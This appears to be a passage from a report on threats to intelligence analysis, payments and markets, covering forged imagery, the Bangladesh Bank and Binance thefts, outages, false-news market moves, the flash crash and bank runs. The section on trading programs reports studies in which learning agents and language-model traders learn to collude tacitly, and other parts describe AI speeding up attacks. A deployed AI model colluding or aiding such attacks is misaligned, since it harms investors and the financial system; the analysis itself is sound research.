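After the failures over Iraq, the US intelligence agencies adopted common analytic standards. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, express their uncertainty and consider other explanations. In the case of the launchers, they would have to state in the briefing that the judgement depends on one picture from an unknown account. But the standards take time to follow, and they do not bind ministers, as Dar's speech showed.

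Under the industry standard C2PA, a camera can attach a cryptographically signed record of when and how it took a picture, and editing software adds each change to that record. If a satellite company signs its pictures as it produces them, a customer can tell whether anyone altered one later. The signature cannot show whether the scene itself was staged, because an enemy can park inflatable launchers in a field for a real satellite to photograph.

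A missing signature proves little at present, because most cameras do not sign anything and many websites remove signatures. If governments signed all their official statements, the unsigned video of Pakistan's military spokesman would have looked suspicious from the start. Leaked material would still arrive unsigned, because leakers have good reason to remove anything that identifies the camera.

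Watermarks such as SynthID mark content made with AI. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* notes that SynthID cannot show whether AI created a whole picture or only changed a real one. SynthID also appears only in the output of tools from Google and any partners, so a forger can use a model that adds no mark.

### Counter-intelligence

Counter-intelligence officers look for deception, so they ask who would gain if the agency believed a report and why the report arrived when it did. If they suspect that an enemy controls a source, they can give that source a detail they have told nobody else and see whether the enemy acts on it.

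During the Second World War, Juan Pujol García, a double agent working for Britain under the code name Garbo, sent Germany reports from 27 imaginary sub-agents. The reports supported one another and helped persuade German commanders to keep forces near Calais after the Normandy landings. Pujol and his British case officer had to invent these people, keep their stories consistent and write their letters. An AI agent could now do this kind of work for thousands of characters.

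The British could also read much of Germany's secret radio traffic, which showed them which lies Germany believed. A forger who posts a picture today usually gets no such feedback, but the breach of the open-source analysis system may have provided some. Ben Bernstein, of the security company Huntress, told Starks that such a system is valuable to an adversary because it shows what analysts search for, which reveals their priorities and blind spots. An intruder could also post a forgery and see whether analysts began searching for the garrison in the picture. Counter-intelligence officers therefore have reason to recheck any public material that seemed to answer the analysts' questions while the intruders had access.

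## Payments: forged transfers, outages and recovery

A bank payment leaves a record at both the sending and receiving banks, and comparing the two usually exposes a forgery within a few days. The money may be gone by then, so the loss depends on how much can be transferred before anyone compares the records.

### The steps of a large payment

Suppose a German shipping company owes a Korean shipyard $40 million. A clerk in the company's treasury department enters the payment in the bank's software, and a manager approves it. The bank then checks that the account holds enough money, that the amount is within the company's limit and that the shipyard is not on a sanctions list.

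The German bank keeps its dollars in an account at a bank in New York, called its correspondent. It sends the correspondent a Swift message asking it to pay the shipyard's bank. The correspondent can tell that the message came from the German bank's system and that nobody altered it on the way, but not whether the manager approved the payment.

No money has moved between banks yet. The correspondent now takes $40 million from the German bank's account and passes it to the New York bank where the shipyard's bank keeps its dollars. The two New York banks can settle through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs. Fedwire settles each payment individually, moving the sum from one bank's account at the Federal Reserve to the other's. Each transfer is final at once, so if the payment was a mistake, the sender can only ask for the money back.

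In the last step, reconciliation, the German bank compares its own list of payments with the statement from its correspondent bank. If a payment on the statement is missing from the list, either nobody at the German bank ordered it or somebody has deleted the record.

A forgery that enters early in this sequence looks genuine at every later step. If an intruder takes over the manager's account, the bank's message to New York will be authentic, and so will the settlement. The banks will find nothing wrong when they reconcile their records, because both have recorded the same payment. Only the company can discover the fraud, by comparing its bank statement with its own invoices.

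### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

Bangladesh's central bank keeps some of its dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. On the evening of 4 February 2016, thieves who had spent months inside the central bank's network used the bank's connection to Swift to send the New York Fed 35 payment orders worth about $951 million. American prosecutors later blamed North Korean hackers. The thieves are not known to have used AI, and they did not break into Swift's own network.

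| Share of the $951 million | What happened to it | The check that mattered |
|---|---|---|
| $850 million (30 orders) | The New York Fed did not pay | A word in the orders matched a name on a sanctions list, so staff examined them |
| $20 million (1 order) | Went towards Sri Lanka and came back | Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment on, queried a misspelt name |
| $81 million (4 orders) | Reached accounts at a bank in Manila | None in time, although about $15 million came back later that year |

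The New York Fed had at first rejected all 35 orders because they did not name the intermediary banks that would pass the money on. The thieves added the names and sent the orders again, and five went through. The rest were stopped by the word "Jupiter", which was the name of both the Manila bank branch's street and a shipping company under American sanctions against Iran. In the Sri Lankan order, the thieves had misspelled "Foundation" as "Fandation".

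These checks saved $870 million, but none of them tested whether Bangladesh Bank wanted to make the payments. An AI agent would probably have filled in the form correctly, spelt the names properly and checked its wording against the published sanctions lists. It would have had more trouble passing a check against the bank's usual pattern of payments. Bangladesh Bank normally sent the New York Fed about two orders a working day, so 35 in one evening should have looked strange however well they were written.

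Reconciliation failed because the thieves had attacked it too. Their software deleted records of the transfers from Bangladesh Bank's computers and stopped the printer that produced paper copies. They also timed the theft around weekends and a public holiday. The orders went out at the start of the Bangladeshi weekend. By the time staff got the printer working on Saturday and found queries from the New York Fed, it had closed for its own weekend. Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines. Most of the money left the Manila accounts on Tuesday, after Bangladesh Bank had asked for its return, and much of it went to casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not then cover.

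Swift responded in 2016 with its Customer Security Programme. Member banks must now separate the computers they use for Swift from the rest of their office network, require a second proof of identity at login and check the software for tampering. They report every year on whether they comply, and since 2021 someone independent of the team responsible has had to assess these reports. Swift also began to offer banks a daily summary of their payments, sent by a separate route. Staff in Dhaka could have used it to reconcile their accounts even though the thieves controlled the bank's own records. Another service, introduced in 2018, can hold a payment that does not fit the sender's usual pattern.

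The daily summary and the login rules would not have helped Fideuram, because its own finance director sent the money to the fraudsters. A hold on unusual payments might have helped by giving the bank time to check.

### The theft from Binance

Cryptocurrency removes most of the points where another bank could intervene. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain, and they accept any transfer that carries a valid cryptographic signature from the sending account. Approving a payment, sending the payment message and settling it become almost a single step, and on the main blockchains no operator can reverse a completed transfer.

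Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $6.3 billion in a hack on 29 October 2026. Its incident report, summarised in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), describes five months of preparation. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, the accounts that hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned what his job was and whom he worked with.

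In September they used the name of a fictitious company to approach another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive, they gave him a coding test that contained malicious software. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets.

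Thieves took about $6.36 billion from Binance in roughly 20 minutes, according to *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (Martin, 2026). Binance found no evidence that the secret keys had leaked, so the thieves apparently got the real service to sign false transfers. An intruder could similarly get a commander's computer to sign a false order.

The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Although Binance's AI tool played a part in the break-in, the tracing company Elliptic found no evidence that AI agents had made decisions in the theft, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026). The thieves moved the proceeds through thousands of transactions that looked automated (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), but ordinary software can do that.

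Some of the stolen tokens came from companies that can freeze them remotely, and these companies froze about $2.85 billion, according to Reuters' *Binance says 'withdrawal recovery work' complete after $6.3 billion crypto heist* (2026). By 23 November more than $2.9 billion had been frozen, seized or returned with American help, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). That is about 46% of the total. The thieves converted much of the rest into ether, which has no issuer that could freeze it.

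This is a better result than Bangladesh Bank achieved, which recovered $35 million of the $101 million that left New York, or about 35%. The bigger difference came before settlement. The New York Fed held back 89% of what the thieves requested before it settled anything, while Binance had no second institution between its signing service and the ledger. When settlement is fast and final, preventing theft therefore depends almost entirely on the sender's own controls. Recovery then depends on what the thieves took, because some tokens have an issuer that can freeze them within minutes, but bitcoin has no issuer.

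Frozen money also takes time to return. The Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) explains that the government typically files a forfeiture claim, and a judge then decides who is entitled to the funds. Binance's customers did not have to wait because the company promised to cover the losses itself, though a poorer exchange might have failed. Binance said it had replaced 98% of the affected tokens by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026).

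### Limits and delays

A transfer limit works even if every other control has failed, provided the intruder cannot change it. A thief can take at most roughly the hourly limit multiplied by the hours before someone notices and stops the payments. The Binance thieves took money at a rate of about $19 billion an hour. If the signing service could have released only $100 million an hour, they would have got about $33 million in the same 20 minutes.

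Such a limit also delays honest customers' withdrawals. According to Reuters, Binance's customers withdrew a net $4.7 billion when it reopened after a two-day stop. At $100 million an hour, paying them would have taken 47 hours, and a wait that long might have frightened more customers into withdrawing. An exchange or bank can reduce such delays by setting a low limit for automatic payments and letting two people raise it once they confirm that the demand is real. The software that enforces the limit should run on a separate machine, because otherwise an intruder who controls the payment system could raise the limit.

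Delaying a payment gives people time to notice fraud. A bank that holds first payments to new accounts can still let regular wages and bills through at once. Since October 2024, British banks have been allowed to hold a customer's payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Over the same period, the European Union has sped up payments by requiring banks to deliver instant euro transfers within ten seconds. Since October 2025, banks must also compare the payee's name with the account number before sending. This check catches a payment to the wrong person, but not one to a thief who has opened an account in a matching name.

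Both protections work only if someone acts in the time available. Bangladesh Bank had four days between the first orders and the Tuesday when most of the money left Manila, but weekends and a holiday across three countries took up nearly all of that time.

### How one bank's outage spreads

An attacker can do damage without stealing anything by stopping a large bank from sending payments. Suppose Bank A normally sends Bank B $90 million a day and receives $100 million from it. If Bank A can still receive payments but can't send them, Bank B pays its $100 million, gets nothing back, and ends the day with $90 million less cash than it expected. Bank B may then delay paying Bank C. Meanwhile, the $100 million sits in Bank A's account, where nobody can use it.

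Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Lee, economists at the New York Fed, studied this in 2020 using records of real Fedwire payments from 2018. For one bank at a time, they removed the payments it had sent on a given day but kept those it had received. They then calculated the balance every other bank would have had at the Federal Reserve that evening, and counted a bank as impaired if its balance was unusually low for that bank.

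When one of the country's five most active banks stopped paying, the outage impaired an average of 38% of the rest of the network, measured by the banks' assets, and more on some days. The economists also estimated that if other banks became nervous and held on to their cash, the value of the missing payments could exceed two and a half times the country's daily economic output.

The 38% figure comes from a simulation. An impaired bank in the study is short of cash, not bankrupt, and it could borrow from the Federal Reserve. The main calculation also assumes that other banks keep paying Bank A all day. In practice, some would telephone, learn of the problem and hold back their payments, which would protect them but leave their customers' bills unpaid. The amount of cash banks keep at the Federal Reserve also changes from year to year, so the same outage would have a different effect today.

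Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) cites a study by Antonis Kotidis and Stacey Schreft of a real cyberattack on a company that supplied technology to banks. The company's customers had trouble sending payments, and the banks expecting those payments ran short of cash. These banks mostly managed by using their reserves or borrowing, and the trouble did not spread much further. The mechanism in the New York Fed's model is therefore real, but the outcome depends on whether banks have spare cash and a lender that is open.

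### Outages at the till

Shoppers are more likely to notice the failure of a card network or payment app. On 1 December 2026 the think tank OMFIF and the company Giesecke+Devrient published a survey of 25 central banks. More than 70% said a 24-hour failure of their country's largest payment provider would pose a critical or significant threat to financial stability (Tronco, 2026, *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*). Yet 92% said offline payment was unavailable in their country or existed only in limited or proprietary forms.

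These are opinions about a hypothetical outage, and with so few central banks, one answer changes a percentage by about four points. Giesecke+Devrient also sells banknotes and offline payment technology, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The figure for offline payment is more reliable, because a central bank should know what its own country has. Federal Reserve staff similarly found no evidence in 2024 of any fully offline digital payment system in regular use.

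Many payment services sold as offline still need to connect later. A shop's terminal records the payment during the outage and sends it for clearing and settlement afterwards, so the shop takes the risk that the customer's account is empty. This works for small sums over an afternoon, but after several days a shop may no longer know how much of its takings it will receive.

In a fully offline system, the customer's card or phone must hold the money, and the seller must be able to accept it without asking a bank. The main difficulty is double spending. If someone breaks the protection on a card holding £40 and copies it 1,000 times, shops could accept £40,000 before any of them reconnects and discovers the duplicates. Designers can make the chip hard to copy and limit how much it holds. According to Tronco, it is unresolved who should bear the remaining loss. In the survey, 71% of central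 banks named offline payment as one of the areas most in need of public intervention.

Cash remains the most widely available fallback. After a ransomware attack on BridgePay, an American payment processor, in February 2026, some shops and local governments could accept only cash. The same outage might also stop cash machines, so cash helps only people who have some at home. It also doesn't cover wages or debts between companies. A bank needs a list of the most urgent of these payments and a way to send them by hand.

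### What the official warnings measure

Several financial authorities warned in 2026 that AI could turn attacks on single firms into a threat to the whole system. The IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026), a post from May, argues that because banks share so much software, attackers could use one flaw found by an AI against many banks at once. The post contains no new measurements. Its evidence about AI is what Claude Mythos Preview could reportedly do, from which it infers the risk of a financial crisis.

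In April 2024, according to Tronco, the IMF put extreme losses from cyber incidents at $2.5 billion, more than four times the 2017 figure. The $2.5 billion estimate reflects attacks made before models like Mythos Preview existed, so it cannot show the effect of AI. The theft from Binance was two and a half times as large, but Binance covered the loss and reopened, so a big loss at one firm is evidently not enough to cause a crisis. The IMF says defenders still benefit because the best models are not widely available and specialised financial software is harder to attack than open-source code, but it expects both advantages to shrink. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a longer paper by IMF staff (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), adds that entirely new methods of attack are not the core concern.

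The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for dangers to the European Union's financial system as a whole, raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). It published a formal warning on 7 July. The rating is the collective judgement of the board's members and does not include a probability or an expected loss.

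The ESRB argues in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) that AI could cause banks to fall behind in fixing software flaws. Experts used to need days or weeks to turn a newly found flaw into a working attack, and the ESRB says AI can now do it in minutes or hours. Banks test each fix before installing it, because a bad fix can itself cause an outage. If dozens of critical fixes arrive together, a bank must either leave some flaws open or cut the testing short. Tests of AI models already provide evidence that attacks can be built faster, and the count of critical flaws is rising, but the claim that banks will fall behind is a forecast. The ESRB also expects AI to strengthen defences, but only gradually over the next few years.

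In a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, Aldasoro and colleagues counted flaws, repairs and test scores, and estimated the cost of an attack. They also found that the share prices of several security companies fell sharply after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Investors may have thought that AI would make the companies' products obsolete, or that banks would use it to defend themselves. Under either explanation, the falls are weak evidence about the danger to payments. In September the BIS also published *When machines attack*, in which Yong (2026) called frontier models "a game changer" because they reduce the skill, time and resources that a sophisticated attack requires. Yong also saw large benefits for defenders in the same abilities. Testers can measure those abilities, but they cannot measure in advance how a payment system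 and its worried users would respond to an attack.

Banco de España was calmer. In its spring report it saw "no evidence of an immediate systemic threat" and warned against alarmism. Part of its reasoning was that nobody had fully and independently confirmed what Mythos Preview could do, but government testers have since confirmed a great deal. Its other argument, which still holds, was that attacks would cause a systemic crisis only if they were simultaneous, severe and prolonged, and hit several banks or a supplier that many banks use. The central bank considers isolated incidents unlikely to matter much for financial stability, and the incidents of 2026 fit that view so far. An AI that can run many attacks in parallel makes simultaneous attacks easier, but it helps less with keeping banks offline for days while their staff work to restore them.

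### Recovery within two hours

Under international standards from 2012, operators of settlement systems should plan to have their critical computers running again within two hours of a disruption. They should also be able to complete the day's settlement by the end of that day, even in extreme circumstances. But in October 2020 a fault in a network device, not an attack, stopped the euro area's main settlement system for almost ten hours.

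The two-hour aim makes most sense when a machine has stopped working. After an integrity attack, a quick restart could make things worse. If an intruder has altered the balances, for example, the system would make final payments from accounts whose true balances nobody knows. Under international guidance from 2016, operators should still aim for two hours but use their judgement, so that they do not spread the damage by resuming too soon. They therefore need a fast way to check whether the data are sound, such as asking the largest member banks for their own records of their balances and comparing these with the system's.

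Regulators also arrange test attacks. In the European version, known as TIBER, specialists study how criminals and spies operate, then try to break into a bank's live systems in the same way. Only a few people at the bank know about the test. Afterwards the attackers and defenders review it together. European law now requires such tests of the most important institutions, usually every three years. Banco de España wants the testers to be able to imitate attackers who use models like Mythos Preview. That seems necessary, but AI models changed so much during 2026 that a test from three years ago would reveal little about current attackers.

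These tests mostly show whether an intruder can get in. In 2024, the European Central Bank tested whether banks can recover. It told 109 banks to assume that every preventive measure had failed and that an attacker had damaged the databases behind their main systems. Most answered a questionnaire, and 28 also had to carry out a real recovery test.

A bank with damaged databases needs a copy of its data that the attacker could not reach. Under Sheltered Harbor, an American scheme, a bank saves its customers' account data every night in a standard format. It encrypts the copy and stores it apart from its own network, in a form that nobody can alter. If the bank can't restore its systems, it or another institution can load the copy and give customers access to their money.

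The copy is up to a day old, so the bank has to reconstruct later payments from the records of the other banks involved. Recovery is harder if an intruder has been changing balances for a month, because the last thirty copies would all contain some of the changes. The bank then needs to have kept older copies too, so that it can find the last sound one and work forward, checking each day's payments against statements held by other banks.

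## Markets and bank runs: false news and automated trading

False news can move a share price without anyone deceiving a bank's staff or getting into its systems, as they would have to do to steal a payment. A share price is the latest sum at which two people agreed to trade, and people change their minds when they hear news. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recalls a fraud from 1814, when a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover with false news that Napoleon was dead. The London market rose before people discovered the hoax, and several participants went to prison for conspiracy.

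### From a false report to forced sales

If someone posts a false report that an explosion has closed a large port, programs will be among the first to read it. Fortune (2013) describes how news companies such as Dow Jones tag the words in an article and give each word a score for good or bad news. A trading program adds up the scores and can sell before any person has read the article. A modern language model judges whole sentences, so a stray word is less likely to mislead it, but a well-written false report still can.

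Many other programs follow prices rather than news, and sell once the first sales have pushed the price down. Market makers, the firms that offer to buy and sell all day, may withdraw their offers at the same moment because they can't tell whether the sellers know something they don't. With fewer buyers left, each sale pushes the price down further.

Some investors then have to sell whether they believe the report or not. For example, a fund might hold $100 million of shares, bought with $80 million of borrowed money and $20 million of its own. Its lender requires the fund's own money to make up at least 20% of the shares' value. If the shares fall by 1%, they are worth $99 million, and the fund's own money falls to $19 million. The fund must then sell about $4 million of shares and use the proceeds to repay part of the loan. Those sales lower the share price for every other fund with a similar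 loan.

The total effect depends on how strongly each fall feeds the next. If every 1% fall causes sales that lower the price by a further *k*%, a 1% shock grows to

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

per cent, as long as *k* is below 1.

| k | Total fall after a 1% shock | Initial shock that would end in a 7% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 3.5% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.7% |

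The last column matters because American exchanges halt trading after a 7% fall. If *k* reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the fall continues until new buyers or a halt interrupts it.

In a real market *k* changes from hour to hour. Bargain hunters lower it, and lenders who tighten their terms raise it. Nobody can measure it in advance, but it is likely to be high when investors have borrowed a lot and buyers are scarce. The same lie might therefore have no effect one week and a large effect another. Danielsson argues for this reason that the state of the system matters more than the size of the shock. An attacker can watch public data for signs of stress, such as large price swings, and wait until they appear. Danielsson adds that a state could create the stress itself before its main attack, for example by spreading a false report that a bank is failing.

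### Three false reports

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account that two explosions at the White House had injured the president. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, lost $136.5 billion in three minutes, according to Reuters figures in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. The Dow Jones index fell by just under 1%, and both indexes soon recovered. The agency's staff disclosed the breach within ten minutes, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes that the message never appeared on the agency's news wire, so any trading firm with a subscription could have checked the claim there.

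The timing suggests that news-reading programs did not cause the fall. Eric Hunsader, who runs the market research firm Nanex, told Fortune that high-frequency traders did not react until 15 seconds after the post, although most of their programs respond within milliseconds. He thinks people sold first and the programs then followed the price. If so, more sceptical news-reading software would not have prevented the fall.

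The second case probably did involve AI. On 22 May 2023 a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. The account @DeItaone posted the claim at 10:06 a.m., and the market fell 0.26% in the next four minutes, according to TweakTown's *AI photo of Pentagon explosion causes panic and stock market dip*. Jamaica Observer's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market* puts the dip at 0.3% and adds that government bonds and gold briefly rose, as they often do when investors are afraid. Snopes is right to say only that the picture may have caused the dip, since the index moves this much on many ordinary mornings, but the rise in bonds and gold makes a connection more likely. Local authorities debunked the claim within 20 minutes, according to the fact-checker Tom Kertscher, and the building in the picture was not the Pentagon.

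The largest move came from a one-sentence false post on X. By 7 April 2025 share prices had been falling for days because of President Trump's new tariffs. At about 8:30 that morning an interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause, and Hassett replied that the president would decide. Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* (2025) describes what followed. At around 10:11 a small account on X posted that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. About two minutes later @DeItaone, an account that calls itself Walter Bloomberg but has no connection with Bloomberg News, repeated the claim to 850,000 followers. The television channel CNBC then put it on screen, and Reuters published a headline citing CNBC.

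Between 10:08 and 10:18 the value of American shares swung by $2.4 trillion. The S&P 500 rose nearly 6% according to the Journal and more than 7% according to Fortune (2025), which presumably measured from a lower starting point. Prices dropped back when the White House denied the report. According to Axios, many of the investors used software that scans headlines for signals to buy or sell. PolitiFact reports that the website ForexLive had warned at 10:14 that nobody could identify the headline's source.

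A trader who saw the claim on X, on CNBC and from Reuters still had only one source, like an analyst whose five reports are all based on one forged picture. The ten-minute window begins three minutes before the earliest post reporters found, so either the rumour was already circulating privately or the market had begun to rise for another reason.

Nothing suggests that AI wrote the tariff headline or the 2013 message, and the one fake that AI probably made had the smallest effect. Traders in April 2025 badly wanted to hear about a tariff pause. Two days later Trump announced one, for most countries but not China, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5% in a day. An AI could write a thousand rumours and see which one spreads, but its success would still depend on what traders were ready to believe. *Narrative Integrity Risk* (Beall, Blask and Reynolds, 2026) claims that AI-enabled, coordinated market manipulation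 is "already well underway". These three cases give that claim little support, although successful manipulation might never be detected.

Someone who forges news for profit also has to trade, and trades leave records. In 2000 Mark Jakob made about $240,000 from a fake press release that briefly cut the share price of Emulex, a technology company, by more than half. The FBI arrested him within a week. Trading records offer no protection against someone who only wants to cause damage and doesn't trade.

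### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Automated trading has also caused serious trouble without false news. On 6 May 2010, the Dow fell 998.5 points, or about 9%, in roughly 36 minutes. Rodríguez Fernández (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*, cites the official finding that a program triggered the fall by selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts that track the S&P 500.

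The program had instructions to sell contracts equal to 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, at any price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly sold them on to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The feedback therefore came from trading volume as well as price. At 2:45 p.m. the futures exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price of the futures began to recover. Trading in many individual shares then broke down because firms that normally bought and sold them had withdrawn. Over the next few minutes, some shares traded at one cent and others at $100,000.

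The official inquiry did not attribute the crash to deception. In 2015, however, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with placing large futures orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year. Economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed.

A 2012 software error at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, mainly harmed Knight itself. Staff had installed new software on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. On 1 August, orders meant for the new code triggered an old, disused function on that server, which kept trading because it could no longer detect when an order was complete. While handling 212 customer orders, it made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Engineers trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new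 code from the seven updated servers. Knight lost more than $460 million and needed a rescue within days.

Neither failure involved AI in today's sense. An intruder inside a trading firm could cause a loss like Knight's by changing one setting, and the staff might well make the same wrong guess about the cause.

### Halts, price bands and cancelled trades

A circuit breaker automatically halts trading when prices move by a set amount. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, American exchanges stop trading shares for 15 minutes. They do so again at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. After 3:25 p.m. only the 20% rule applies. A halt gives traders time to check a report and buyers time to find money. In the calculation above, with *k* at 0.9, the fall from a 1% shock would pass 7% in the twelfth round, so a halt could prevent at most the last three points of the 10% fall.

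These rules would not have halted trading after any of the three false reports. The falls of 2013 and 2023 were far too small, and the rules do not apply to rises like the one in 2025. The prospect of a halt can also frighten people into selling early, while they still can. China introduced circuit breakers at 5% and 7% in January 2016. On the fourth trading day, the market hit both limits and closed within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the scheme. The American limits are further apart, which leaves more room to trade after the first halt. They halted trading four times in March 2020, when the bad news was real and prices resumed falling afterwards.

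Price bands offer similar protection for single shares. For most of the day, a large company's shares cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. These bands would now prevent such a share from selling for one cent during a crash. But on 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300 of these pauses, many in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders who couldn't see prices for everything in a fund's basket didn't know what the fund was worth, and some stopped trading it.

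Brokers must also check orders automatically before sending them to an exchange. This rule already applied to Knight in 2012. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account where the mistaken trades piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Like a bank's transfer limit, this kind of limit needs to run on a separate machine.

Exchanges can cancel trades. After the 2010 crash they cancelled more than 20,000, all at prices at least 60% away from those just before it, so a sale at 55% below the earlier price stood. In Knight's case they cancelled trades in only six stocks, and the firm had to bear most of its losses. These rules cover trades at absurd prices, so someone who sold at the going price because of a false report usually has to accept the loss.

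### Programs that learn to collude

Trading programs can also distort prices slowly, in a market that looks calm. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which a few speculators know something about an asset's true value. If they all trade heavily on this knowledge, the price soon reflects it and their profits shrink. They would earn more if they all held back, but each could then gain by trading a little more than the others.

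The economists replaced the speculators with programs that learn by trial and error and cannot communicate. The programs learned to trade less aggressively without being told to or making an agreement, and they earned more than they could have in a competitive market. This hurt other investors by making prices less informative and trading more expensive.

Dou and colleagues found two causes. In some markets, the programs learned to punish one another. When the price moved too far, a program treated this as a sign that a rival had traded heavily, and traded heavily itself for a while, which cost them both money. This worked when few random trades obscured the signal and many investors paid little attention to new information. In other markets, the cause was a flaw in how the programs learned. A program that tried a bold strategy and lost through bad luck would drop it permanently, and because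 every program had this flaw, they all became cautious.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, replies that collusion requires a secret agreement and intent. This is a fair objection to the word, and it matters in court because competition law mostly targets agreements, but investors get worse prices whether or not the behavior counts as collusion.

The doubts about realism are more serious. Yang (2025), discussing the paper at a workshop, noted that it studies simple learning programs after they have finished learning, in a game that repeats for ever. A real market might change long before the programs finished learning. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), which concerns programs that set shop prices, found that training such programs in isolation takes a prohibitively long time, though better designs might shorten it.

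Language models may also behave differently from these simple programs. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) shows that language-model traders can look far more competitive than theory predicts in a thin market, where each trade moves the price a lot. In a deep market, the same traders can look more collusive than a full cartel. Any test for collusion therefore has to allow for market depth. Untrained models rarely tried to start a price war against a cheat, and further training did not teach them to. Nobody has yet publicly shown this kind of collusion in a real share market. The closest evidence comes from German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after two neighbouring rivals had apparently both adopted pricing software.

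### Similar models in a crisis

Danielsson worries more about programs all selling at once than about programs holding back. Only a few companies can afford to build the most capable models, so he expects most banks and funds to use the same models and the same few data suppliers. They would then see the same danger at the same moment. If they all sold, nobody would be left to buy, and prices would fall further than the news justified.

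When a crisis starts, a firm has to choose whether to run or stay, and the firms that run first lose least. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion. An AI can make this choice in seconds, so Danielsson thinks crises that used to take days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. He also thinks AIs could calm the market by holding on or even buying if they judged the shock to be survivable.

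One reply is that this danger is old. As Danielsson himself points out, funds with similar strategies sold together in August 2007 without sharing any AI. Another is that two firms using the same model can get different advice if their data, limits and aims differ, though how much this would help is unclear. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents running on the same model may make the same errors, and that a market able to absorb random mistakes may not absorb shared ones.

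Rodríguez Fernández cites some evidence on both sides. The IMF found that funds run with AI traded more than other funds, and that their trading jumped in March 2020. This fits Danielsson's argument, though it does not show that the funds were all selling the same things. On the other side, in Bank of England figures from April 2025, only 2% of the AI uses reported by British financial firms were fully autonomous, though that share has probably grown since. Supervisors could get better evidence by testing the systems banks use on the same invented crisis and counting how many sell.

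### How fast a bank can lose its deposits

A bank lends out or invests most of its deposits, so even a sound bank cannot repay every depositor at once. A depositor who expects others to withdraw therefore has a reason to withdraw first.

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which served mostly technology companies, announced a $1.8 billion loss on investments it had sold and a plan to raise $2.25 billion. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day. Managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, which would have brought the total to about 85% of the bank's deposits, but regulators closed the bank first. The Federal Reserve compared the run with two from the 2008 financial crisis.

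| Bank | Withdrawals | Time | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | $19 billion | 16 days | $1.2 billion |
| Wachovia, 2008 | $10 billion | 8 days | $1.3 billion |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Over $40 billion | 1 day | Over $40 billion |

AI played no known part, and the losses that alarmed people were real. The bank was also unusually vulnerable to a run. Its customers shared the same investors and talked to one another on social media, and about 94% of its deposits by value were uninsured, according to Rodríguez Fernández.

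In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) used payment records to identify 22 banks that suffered runs in that month's panic, of which only two failed. A fairly small number of large depositors drove the withdrawals. A rumour would therefore be more likely to break a bank if it convinced a few company treasurers than if it convinced many ordinary savers. Treasurers can call the bank to check a rumour, but they cannot be sure that other treasurers will believe the bank's answer.

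### AI-written rumours about banks

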